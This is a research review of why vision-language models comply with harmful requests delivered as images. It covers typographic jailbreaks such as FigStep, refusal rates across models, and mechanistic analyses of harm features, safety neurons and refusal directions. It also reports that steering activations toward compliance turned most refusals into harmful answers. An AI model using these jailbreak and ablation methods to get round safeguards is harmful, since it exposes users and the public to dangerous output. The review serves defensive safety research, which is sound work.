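
Words in an image can cause a vision-language model to mislabel it, and the language model may also follow them as instructions. In *FigStep*, first released in 2023, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) found that six open models complied with an average of 82.5% of harmful requests shown as rendered text. Based on further experiments and an analysis of the models' embeddings, they attribute this to weak safety alignment of visual embeddings. This explanation is consistent with the imbalance between text and images in refusal training.

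Newer models vary much more. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) compared 1,000 typed prompts designed to get past safeguards with the same prompts rendered as images. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed prompts and at most 7.7% of the rendered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and 21.6%. The differences were smaller for Mistral-Large-3 (85.0% and 75.5%) and Qwen3-VL-4B (48.9% and 48.2%).

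Rendering a request as an image therefore no longer reliably increases compliance. However, this doesn't show that GPT-4o and Claude have better safeguards for images than for text. Some of the prompts depend on exact strings of characters, which may lose their effect in a picture. For one such group, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 76.4% to 4.9%. It also fell for the largest group, ordinary written prompts, but only from 10.1% to 2.2%.

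The comparison also doesn't say why a model failed to comply. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, separate the possible outcomes:

P(refusal) + P(not following) + P(compliance) = 1

The middle term covers answers that neither refuse nor do what the request asks. On rendered requests, Llama 3.2 Vision complied in only 4% of cases, but 84% of its answers did neither. A model may therefore have a low compliance rate because it is confused, not because it has recognised the harm.

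### Three explanations and what they predict

The explanations differ in where the process fails between the picture and the refusal. The table gives the pattern each predicts when a model refuses a typed request but complies with the same request shown in a picture.

| Explanation | Text harm feature on the rendered request | Refusal direction | Change that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
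| The words are not read | Near zero at every layer | Low throughout | Making the words easier to read |
| They are read too late | Near zero until the late layers | Rises late or weakly | Supplying the late activations to an earlier layer |
| They are read but not treated as the user's request | As strong and as early as for typed text | Low despite the harm feature | Training the model to apply the same rules to text in images |

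If the model fails to read the words in the picture, that can explain why it doesn't refuse, but not why it answers the request in detail, because a model cannot carry out instructions it has not understood. Poor reading could explain compliance only if the model read enough to answer but not enough to activate the harm feature.

Ren and colleagues found signs that LLaVA-1.5 partially reads text in images. The model could not transcribe a request rendered as an image, but when the researchers looked up the vocabulary word closest to each image token, they found fragments of the request, including "illegal" and "method". This shows that some of the content reached the language model's input, but not that a harm feature fired there.

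Qwen2.5-VL is harder to explain in this way. It transcribed rendered words accurately but answered 60% of the rendered requests without refusing. InternVL 2.5, which also read accurately, answered 22%, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 48%. Ren and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL are evidence against their suggestion that the ability to read text substantially strengthens a model's resistance. The gap between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5 suggests that safety training matters more.

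**They are read too late.** This would extend to harmful words the late alignment that Nikankin and colleagues found in other tasks. The most relevant measurements are in Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, although they track refusal and not harm. The researchers made a list of words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer l, they converted the activation at the last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, h(l), and compared these with a vector r that is 1 for the refusal words and 0 for all others:

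F(l) = cosine similarity between h(l) and r

F(l) was lower for indirect harmful requests than for direct ones, and peaked in later layers. It peaked even later when the indirect requests came with generated pictures. Models were more likely to comply when the peak was late.

This supports a delay in refusal, but it is weaker evidence of a delay in reading, because the words of a request might activate a harm feature early and affect refusal only later. The clearest delay also involved generated pictures, not rendered text alone. Direct requests with a matching picture produced a strong refusal signal across the layers, so adding a picture is not enough to cause the delay.

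Jiang and colleagues combined F(l) over the most informative layers to detect harmful inputs. In LLaVA, the detector had an AUC of 0.976 on the text-based test FigTxt and 0.846 on the image-based test FigImg. The signal was therefore less reliable for images, but still useful for detection.

**The model may read the words but not treat them as the user's request.** It may learn to refuse harmful requests that the user types, but treat words in a picture as material to work with. If the typed text only asks the model to deal with the picture, the harmful request in the picture could activate a harm feature without leading to a refusal. Qwen2.5-VL's behaviour fits this explanation, since it reads the words and often complies, but nobody appears to have measured its harm features on these inputs.

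Recent training methods address this possibility. For example, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes adding a system instruction during training to treat any instructions in images as part of the user's input, under the same rules. Even if such training works, that would not show that this possibility was the original cause of the failure. The failure is also far from universal. Under a neutral query, the models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) refused 61–100% of rendered harmful text, compared with 10–93% of natural harmful images.

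The explanations can also apply together. LLaVA-1.5 might read only fragments and process them late, while a newer model reads everything but applies its safeguards inconsistently. Gong and colleagues' explanation, weak safety alignment of visual embeddings, leaves open whether harm features fail to fire or fire without causing a refusal.

### Text-image alignment and compliance

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether models comply more often when a rendered prompt has a representation close to that of its typed version. They used two separate embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which turn both images and text into vectors. They scaled the image vector a and the text vector b to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

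d = ‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

A smaller distance means closer alignment. The researchers rendered the 1,000 prompts at 12 text sizes and compared the average distance with the compliance rate at each size. Compliance tended to be higher at sizes with closer alignment. Across the four models, the correlation between distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

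Although the study used 1,000 prompts, each correlation is computed from only 12 averages. Legibility could explain much of the result, because text too small to read has a representation far from that of the typed version and is also hard for a model to follow. Without the two smallest sizes, the published JinaCLIP averages give correlations of about 0.2 for GPT-4o, 0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL. The relationship disappears or reverses for three of the four models, though ten averages are too few for a precise estimate.

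Balakrishnan and colleagues found similar correlations, from −0.72 to −0.89, when they kept the text size fixed and blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the images. These changes also make words harder to read, so they do not remove the problem.

The distances also come from the embedding models, not from inside the four models that answered the prompts, so they don't show whether a harm feature fired, at which layer, or whether it influenced the answer. The results do suggest that a model needs to read a rendered request before it can comply, so a complete failure to read the request is unlikely to explain most compliance.

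### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published measurements of SAE harm features on matched requests that are typed in one version and rendered as pictures in the other. The features that Luo and colleagues found in a jointly trained dictionary are obvious candidates for this test. A suitable test would pair each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one and present both in typed and rendered form. The rendered versions would all come with the same neutral typed instruction, and the typed versions would come with a blank picture so that every input contains an image.

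For a harm feature f at layer l, the researcher would calculate two differences and their ratio:

T(l) = f(typed harmful) − f(typed harmless)

I(l) = f(rendered harmful) − f(rendered harmless)

R(l) = I(l) / T(l)

The ratio is meaningful only at layers where T(l) is clearly above zero. If the model does not read the words, R(l) should be near 0 throughout. If it reads them too late, R(l) should be near 0 in the middle layers and rise towards 1 in the late ones. If it reads them but does not treat them as the user's request, R(l) should be near 1 from the layers where the feature first responds to typed text.

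The activations should come from the tokens that carry the request (text tokens in the typed version, image tokens in the rendered one) and from the last token of the prompt. A request may cover hundreds of image tokens but only about 20 text tokens, so the highest activation is more likely to be large by chance in the picture. The rendered harmless request controls for this. Activations at the last token show whether the information has reached the position where the answer begins.

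A separate transcription test would show whether the model can read the words. The researcher would also need to check how well the SAE reconstructs the image tokens, as in any test of a feature on images. A simple classifier trained on the full activations could provide a second check.

Finally, the analysis should separate results by whether the model refused, failed to follow the request or complied. If R(l) is equally high for refusals and compliance, the failure to refuse probably occurs after the model detects the harm. Ablating the feature on rendered requests that the model normally refuses would then show whether those refusals depend on it.

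## Why recognising harm in an image does not ensure refusal

Safety training on violent text only partly protects a vision-language model against violent pictures, even if the model has a single violence feature that fires on both. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that harmful intent conveyed visually can evade text-based safety training in frontier models.

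Harmful images seem to affect the parts of a model that produce refusals, but less strongly and less reliably than harmful text does. It is less clear whether models usually miss the harm or recognise it and comply anyway. The main experiments on this question measured neurons or directions in activation space, not SAE features, so they are only indirect evidence about harm features.

### From shared features to shared safeguards

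The argument that text safeguards should extend to images has three steps:

1. A shared harm feature fires on the picture.
2. In text, that feature helps to cause refusal.
3. Later layers respond to the feature in the same way whether text or a picture activated it.

If all three are true and the feature fires strongly enough, the model should refuse.

Even in text, recognising harm is only loosely linked to refusal. The general harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet contributed more to a refusal than any other feature, but that result comes from a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions. *REINS* (2026), which steers language models with SAE features, found that strengthening refusal did not reliably stop models from answering disguised harmful requests. Also suppressing the features that help the model continue with a harmful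 answer worked better.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) lists other cases where a model's behaviour doesn't match what it represents. For example, Roy and colleagues found that directions identified by simple classifiers had no causal effect on refusal.

Later layers may also treat images and text differently. If all the refusal examples in training are text, the model could learn to refuse whenever a harm feature is active, or only when the user's words also express a harmful request. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, but only the first would make the model refuse an innocent question about a harmful image.

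It is often better for a model to refuse only when the image and text together amount to a harmful request. A model that refused whenever a harm feature fired would be unable to describe many news photographs or answer many questions about history. Failing to refuse is a safety failure only when the combined request is harmful.

### Missing a risk and missing its implication

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose text is harmless on its own. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm was in the picture.

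They then examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model missed the visual risk. In one, it gave ordinary communication advice without mentioning that the woman in the picture was holding a gun. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous element but missed its safety implication. For example, it correctly identified an object as a firearm and gave advice about it without questioning the request. That advice began with a standard precaution for handling guns, so sorting answers into these two groups depends partly on judgement.

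The 63% figure suggests that recognising what is in a picture is often not enough to make a model refuse. But Xiao and colleagues sorted the failures by reading the answers, which does not show what the model represented. A model may have represented a gun that it never mentions. If it does name the gun, it has recognised the object, but its harm features may not have fired.

Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers where refusal emerges. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text tokens, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention on image tokens. They conclude that the model attends too little to visual risks.

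These percentages are hard to compare because an image has many more tokens than a question. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word among 10 would receive 10%, while 10 harmful image tokens among 500 would receive 2%. A fairer measure would divide each share by what it would be if attention were even.

### Refusal rates across ten models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports the largest controlled comparison, covering ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested on every combination of 472 harmful intents, eight image conditions and three types of query, or about 11,300 inputs. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request rendered as text in three styles.

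The direct query states the harmful request, and the safe query is an unrelated harmless question. The neutral query refers to the activity in the picture, so it is harmful only if the picture is. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the refusal rate for the most informative combinations.

| Model | Direct, no image | Direct, harmful picture | Safe, harmful picture | Neutral, harmful picture | Neutral, rendered text |
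|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
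| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the user stated the harmful request, the picture usually made little difference. Refusal rates were high partly because the researchers kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

The two main exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen2.5-VL refused less often with a harmful picture, and in about half the cases where it switched to complying, it mentioned the picture first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, even a blank one. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) similarly reports that refusal depends on whether an image is attached and on irrelevant properties of that image. A test of whether harm in a picture affects refusal therefore needs a harmless picture as the baseline, not just a prompt without a picture.

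The researchers conclude from the safe-query results that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal, but answering a harmless question unrelated to the image is the right response. Several models refused about as often with a harmless photograph as with a harmful image. Gemma 4, for instance, refused 19.2% of safe queries with a harmless photograph and 17.4% with a harmful image. The harm had a clearer effect in Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 8.8% with a harmless photograph and 24.8% with a harmful image.

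With the neutral query, the best test of harm in the picture, every model refused rendered harmful text (61–100%) more often than natural harmful images (10–93%). The researchers conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image.

This is plausible, but some of the gap could also arise because rendered text states the request exactly, while a picture may only hint at it. Fraud, for example, is hard to convey in a photograph.

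Four models refused at least 88% of neutral queries with harmful pictures, so safeguards can work well on images. But the same table shows that refusal rates can differ greatly between versions of a model. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of these queries, while its reasoning version refused only 50.8%, even though both refused nearly all typed requests.

### Neurons that affect refusal

The researchers next looked for the neurons behind these refusals. A neuron here is one channel in the output of an MLP or attention component, unlike an SAE feature, whose direction can combine many channels. They used the same basic method for typed requests and for pictures with a neutral query:

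1. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful inputs that the model refused from safe inputs that it answered. This reduced about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates.
2. They replaced the activations of the strongest candidates, one at a time, with each neuron's average on safe inputs, and checked whether refusal became less likely.
3. They kept the confirmed neurons fixed at their safe averages and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when one stops working.

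The effect of neuron n is

effect(n) = P(refusal) − P(refusal with neuron n at its safe average)

where P(refusal) is the probability that the answer's first token begins a standard refusal. A neuron counted only if its average effect was significantly larger than that of 300 control neurons.

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of the total. It found only 0 to 9 visual safety neurons per model, even though the visual search covered more components. The table shows how refusal changed, in percentage points, when the researchers ablated each group.

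| Neurons ablated | Direct harmful query, average (range) | Neutral query with harmful picture, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety neurons | −43 (−87 to −8) | −20 (−33 to 0) |
| Visual safety neurons | +1 (−1 to +6) | +5 (−7 to +24) |

The most important result for the shared-safeguard argument is that neurons found using only typed requests also help the model refuse harmful pictures. Without these text neurons, the average refusal rate for such pictures fell from about 65% to 46%, so the neurons account for only some of the model's refusals. This supports the idea that text and images share part of the refusal mechanism, but it does not show that they share harm features.

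The visual neurons were less useful. In Qwen2.5-VL, ablating one neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on pictures from the dataset used to find it, but had no effect on refusal in the larger test. About 82% of the harmful pictures in that dataset came from one source, so the neuron may have responded to something peculiar to that source.

Some of the text neurons may control how a model phrases a refusal rather than whether it refuses. On a new set of typed requests, ablation reduced Gemma 4's use of standard refusal phrases by 23.5 points, but its refusals, as counted by GPT-4o, fell by only 2 points. In most of the other models, ablation had a larger effect on whether the model refused. General ability changed little, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test moving by at most 0.3 points.

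### Five directions for text and fifty for images

Neurons may be the wrong unit for studying visual safety, so the researchers also looked for directions in activation space. They ranked directions by how well each separates harmful inputs from safe ones, removed the best k, and measured the change in refusal:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, for i from 1 to k

Here h is the activation and each vᵢ is a direction of length 1. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. The researchers conclude that about 5 directions account for text safety, while visual safety involves at least 50. In the four models they could test with images, refusal fell by 9 to 35 points more when they removed 50 directions than when they removed 5.

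These numbers are less precise than they appear. Removing the five text directions left nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL's refusals in place, so those directions cannot account for all of its safety behaviour on text. The GLM-4.1V result is more convincing because removing five directions lowered its refusal of harmful text by 48 points. However, the model refused too few harmful pictures for a comparison.

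The random control also weakens the contrast. Removing 50 random directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered its refusal of images by 25 points. With the effect of random directions subtracted, the visual effect grew only from 22 points with five directions removed to 28 with 50 removed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the spread is specific to safety and how much comes from images being more complex in general.

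Visual safety is probably more spread out than text safety in these models, although the figures 5 and 50 do not count separate safety concepts. If visual harm is spread out in the same way, one SAE harm feature may capture only part of what leads a model to refuse an image.

### Layers that separate harmful text but not harmful pictures

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, looked for the point where Llama-3.2-11B-Vision begins to treat harmful and benign inputs differently. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token and calculated

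gap = average cos(benign, another benign) − average cos(benign, harmful)

using 100 pairs of each kind. A positive gap means that harmful inputs look less like benign ones than benign inputs look like each other. For text, the gap appeared around layer 9, peaked near layer 20 and then shrank. For image-text pairs, in which the picture carried the harm, they saw no significant gap between layers 9 and 20. They conclude that the model's text "safety layers" stay inactive for harmful pictures.

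This shows a difference between text and images, but "inactive" is too strong, because cosine similarity can be high even when two activations differ in a small but important way. Suppose a benign picture gives the activation (10, −1) and a harmful one gives (10, 1). The second number separates them, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the first number is large and the same in both.

Li and colleagues then left the model itself unchanged and trained two alterations to its input that make it refuse harmful pictures more often. One was a set of extra token vectors, and the other was a small change to the processed image. Average refusal of harmful inputs rose from 25% to 82% with the extra tokens and to 84% with the changed image. Refusal of harmless inputs rose from 0.25% to 0.5% with the extra tokens and to 7.75% with the changed image.

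The improvement extended to types of harm missing from the training examples, such as privacy violations. The extra inputs also changed the activations of harmful pairs much more than those of benign pairs, and this difference grew over roughly layers 9 to 20. These results are good evidence that harmful pictures can trigger refusal through the same layers as text, but weaker evidence that these layers detect harm, because an input trained to produce refusals should affect the layers that produce them.

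The training also showed that a model can easily rely on a question's wording instead of the picture. Li and colleagues included harmless pictures in the training data, with questions phrased like the harmful ones. When they left these examples out, the model refused more than 90% of such harmless inputs.

### Recognising harm and still complying

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that models often recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it. They challenge an earlier account that adding an image makes it harder for the model to tell harmful inputs from benign ones. Much of the evidence for that account came from requests researchers had reworded to move the harm into the picture, so the new wording could have caused the failure. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful text unchanged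 and added a picture.

A study of three older models, including LLaVA-1.5, provides two main pieces of evidence. First, the models' last-token activations formed separate groups for benign requests, harmful requests that the models refused and harmful requests that they answered. Second, many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, which suggests that the models had noticed the risk.

The separation between refusals and harmful answers is unsurprising, because the last token's activation determines how the answer begins. The difference between answered harmful requests and benign ones is more informative. However, the harm was in the text, so the results do not show that the models recognised harm in a picture.

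To explain how the picture changes the outcome, Wei and colleagues define a direction that points from refusal towards compliance:

d = (mean complied − mean refused) / ‖mean complied − mean refused‖

They then measure how far adding the picture moves the activation along this direction:

Δh = h(picture and text) − h(text alone)

s = Δh · d

As an example with invented numbers, let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and suppose that the picture shifts the activation by Δh = (2, 1). The projection is then

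s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

The part of the shift along d is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d. In this account, the part along d pushes the model towards compliance, and the remainder carries other information about the picture.

The researchers' defence takes Δh, the change caused by adding the picture, and removes the part that lies along d. If the text alone gave (1, 1) and adding the picture gave (3, 2), the defence would change the result to (1.8, 0.4). This would lower the projection onto d from 3.4 to 1.4, its value for the text alone. The defence acts only when s, the projection of Δh onto d, is more than 0.2 times the length of Δh. Here the ratio is 0.89, so the correction would apply.

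In one test on LLaVA-1.5, the defence reduced harmful compliance from 84.9% to 12.4%. Scores on two tests of general ability did not change, and the score on a third test fell by half a point. Moving activations the opposite way, towards compliance, turned 68–80% of refusals into harmful answers. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal in LLaVA-1.5.

Wei and colleagues found that pictures with clearer harmful content led to larger shifts towards compliance and more harmful answers. This also conflicts with the simplest version of the shared-safeguard argument, which holds that recognising harm in a picture triggers refusal and so predicts more refusals when the harm is clearer. The picture may give the model useful context for carrying out the request without strengthening the signal to refuse it.

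### Text refusal directions on images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, provide the best evidence that text safeguards can extend to images. They calculated a refusal direction r from text prompts alone, then strengthened each image input's existing component along that direction:

h′ = h + α (h · r) r

Here α sets the strength. In most layers of three models, this caused more refusals of harmful pictures than of harmless ones. It also caused many false refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused to describe 96.4% of harmless pictures.

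The cause was an offset that all image inputs share. Even a harmless picture had a large component along the refusal direction, so the steering strengthened refusal for almost everything. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this offset from randomly coloured images, which contain no meaningful scene, and subtracted it:

centred h = h − average h for coloured images

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless picture has a projection of 2.9, a harmful one has 4.0, and the coloured images average 3.0. Subtracting that average gives centred projections of −0.1 and 1.0. The final method strengthens only positive values, so it increases the harmful picture's value and leaves the harmless picture's value unchanged.

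The table shows the percentage of pictures that the models refused to describe. Both steered columns use the full method apart from centring.

| Model | Pictures | No steering | Steering without centring | Steering with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Harmless | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Harmful | 18.2 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | Harmless | 0.1 | 99.2 | 7.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | Harmful | 0.2 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
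| InternVL 3.5 8B | Harmless | 0.5 | 63.9 | 10.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | Harmful | 11.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |

With centring, a direction learned only from text separates harmful pictures from harmless ones fairly well, so the models represent some of that difference even though they rarely refuse without steering. Results on video were less consistent. Refusal of unsafe videos with harmless questions rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5.

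A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement, because describing a violent photograph can be legitimate. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU from 50.8% to 38.2%, though the other four models kept their scores.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar transfer. They took the average activation for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it answered. Adding this direction at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B increased refusal much more for risky image requests than for benign ones.

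After further training of this direction, the share of answers on one benchmark that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the method did not just make the model refuse everything. However, the direction comes partly from image inputs, so this result is less direct evidence of transfer from text.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies measured different things and put the harm in different places, so several of these results seem to contradict one another. Most of the studies used dense directions, which researchers calculate from ordinary activations without a dictionary of features.

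| Study | What it measures | Where the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Neurons and dense directions | Text, picture or both |
| Li and colleagues | Similarity of whole activations | Picture |
| Wei and colleagues | Dense direction | Mainly text with a picture added |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Dense direction from text | Picture or video, sometimes with harmful text |
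| Xiao and colleagues | Dense directions and attention | Mainly the picture or its combination with text |
| Luo and colleagues (DACO) | SAE features | Picture and text together |
| *REINS* | SAE features | Text |

Strengthening one text direction can make a model refuse more images even if visual safety is spread over 50 directions. D'Incà and colleagues tested whether strengthening a direction is enough to cause refusals, while the safety-neuron study tested which directions a model needs for the refusals it already makes. The two results are compatible because a model may have many routes to refusal, in which case strengthening one is enough to cause a refusal even though removing one would not prevent it.

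Li and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of D'Incà and colleagues, possibly because of the shared image offset. A large offset makes all image inputs look alike, which could hide a difference between harmful and benign pictures. Repeating the layer analysis with centred activations would test this. If a gap appeared around layer 9, the text safety layers would be receiving a signal from harmful pictures after all.

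Wei and colleagues' results can also fit with the layer analysis. A model may recognise harm in the user's words but still comply when a picture is present, and it may also fail to recognise harm that appears only in a picture. A defence against one of these failures might not work against the other.

The remaining disagreement is about pictures paired with harmless text. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model barely registers the harm. But in 63% of failures, Qwen3-VL-8B missed only the implication, which suggests that it often recognises at least the dangerous object. A weak signal could explain both results. *V-DEAL* (2026) found such a signal in video tests on six models. Harmful videos with harmless questions moved activations further towards refusal than harmless text did, but usually less far than harmful text did.

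SAE features could help settle the question, but nobody appears to have used them for this. DACO's steering made models safer, but Luo and colleagues did not measure its harm features on images alone. *Dr. No* (2026) steers SAE features to control whether vision-language models answer, but it targets questions the models should decline for lack of support, not harmful requests.

The test suggested for rendered requests would also work for harmful pictures paired with a neutral question. It compares a harm feature's activation when the model refuses with its activation when the model complies. A much weaker activation when the model complies would suggest that it fails to recognise the harm in those cases.

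## Weapon, violence and scam images as tests of a detector

A harm feature can reveal what a model represents and still be a poor warning. To work as a warning, it has to fire on dangerous images and stay at zero on harmless ones that look similar. This is harder for some kinds of harm than for others.

A clear photograph of a weapon usually contains enough information to identify it. Violence is an act, so the model has to infer it from how people and objects are arranged at a single moment. A scam depends on a false claim and its purpose, both of which may be invisible. For example, a fake login page can match the real one in everything except its web address.

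### Hard pairs

A feature that fires on guns but not on sunsets has passed only an easy test. Harder tests use pairs of images that share most of their content. The four pairs below are hypothetical, and the table lists the responses ideal features should give, not measured results.

| Pair | What separates the two | Feature for the content | Feature used as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy gun and real gun | Materials, markings, size | A gun-shape feature fires on both | Fires on the real gun only |
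| Kitchen knife on a chopping board and knife held towards a person | What the people are doing | A knife feature fires on both | A threat feature fires on the second only |
| News photograph of a shooting and film still of one | Often only the source or caption | A violence feature fires on both | A feature for real violence fires on the news photograph only |
| Phishing page and lesson about phishing | Whom the page addresses and what it asks for | A phishing feature fires on both | Fires on the page that tries to collect a password |

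A feature that fires on both pictures in a pair may be working correctly. For example, a model needs to represent knives to answer cooking questions, but it would be a mistake to treat its knife feature as a harm detector.

A film still can look exactly like a news photograph, and a realistic replica can look exactly like a real gun, so a feature that responds only to the image cannot reliably separate either pair. A robber can also threaten someone with a toy gun, and then the threat feature should fire but the real-gun feature should not.

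The phishing lesson is difficult because it may include a screenshot of a phishing page. The image tokens covering the screenshot could activate the same features as a real phishing page would, and only the surrounding explanation would differ. Reading the features at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole picture, might therefore work better than taking the strongest activation on any image token. The user's purpose also matters, because someone who uploads a phishing page to ask whether it is genuine needs a warning rather than a refusal.

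A detector applies one threshold to every image, so it can fail even when its feature ranks each pair correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat feature has an activation of 6 on a knife attack in a street and 4 on a street stall that sells knives. In a kitchen, its activation is 3 on a knife attack and 1 on someone cooking. The feature ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the kitchen attack also flags the stall.

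### A tested pair: the worker and the excavator

This problem occurs in real models. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) built 355 pairs of construction-site images that differ only in whether a worker stands close to an excavator or well away from it. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether the worker was close enough for the machine to hit them.

Both models represented the distance, since simple classifiers trained on their activations could distinguish near from far in unfamiliar scenes, with AUCs of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Qwen gave the near scene the higher hazard score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. But Qwen still classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them as hazardous.

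Zhou explains this by splitting the hazard score into two parts:

score = b + Δr

Here r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, b is the average score of far scenes, and Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer. A score above zero means "hazard". With invented values of b = 3 and Δ = 2, the far scene scores 3 and the near scene scores 5. The near scene correctly scores higher, but the detector labels both scenes as hazards.

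To find the source of b, Zhou removed the worker from each scene. Qwen then classified only 11% of the scenes as hazardous, so the excavator alone was not the main cause. Adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger did, and InternVL's score 3.2 times as much. Both models responded mainly to a worker and an excavator appearing together.

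The images are composites, and distance in a picture may not match distance on the ground. Some labels could therefore be wrong, but probably not enough to explain a false-alarm rate of 100%.

A threat feature could fail in the same way, by firing on any picture that contains a person and a knife. A useful test would add a third image of an empty kitchen with the knife on the board. The feature's activation should rise much more from the cooking image to the threatening image than from the empty kitchen to the cooking image.

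### Image guards on weapons and violence

Image guards are models that developers train to label content as safe or unsafe. *SingGuard* (2026), published in June by a team at Ant Group, introduces a new family of guards and compares it with existing systems on images without accompanying text. The scores are F1 values, which combine two rates:

precision = harmful images flagged / all images flagged

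recall = harmful images flagged / all harmful images

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The table shows three of the six image categories and the average over all six.

| System | Weapons | Violence | Hateful memes | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.6498 | 0.4699 |
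| Llama Guard 4 | 0.6634 | 0.6724 | 0.6743 | 0.6599 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.7627 | 0.7391 | 0.8209 | 0.7081 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.9162 | 0.9913 | 0.6587 | 0.7814 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.8675 | 0.8769 | 0.8779 | 0.8114 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.9028 | 0.8515 | 0.8675 | 0.8570 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.9765 | 1.0000 | 0.8504 | 0.9141 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision almost completely failed on weapon images, with an F1 score of 0.0025, and scored 0.1875 on violent images. If it raised no false alarms, it flagged about 1 in 800 weapon images and about 1 in 10 violent images.

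Middling scores are harder to interpret, because F1 depends on the share of test images that are harmful. If half are harmful, a guard that flags every image has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of about 0.67 in all three categories.

The perfect score on violence suggests that this test contains few hard pairs. Hateful memes were harder, and no system scored above 0.88 on them. LlavaGuard scored 0.99 on violence but 0.66 on memes, which shows that a detector can do well on visible harm and much worse on harm that depends on meaning. The comparison has no category for scams or phishing. Hateful memes are the closest of its six categories, because a meme can combine an ordinary picture with words that are harmless on their own.

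The SingGuard team ran the comparison, and their training data included other parts of some of the same datasets, so their system's lead may be smaller on unfamiliar images. The gap between Llama Guard 3 Vision and the rest is too large for this to matter.

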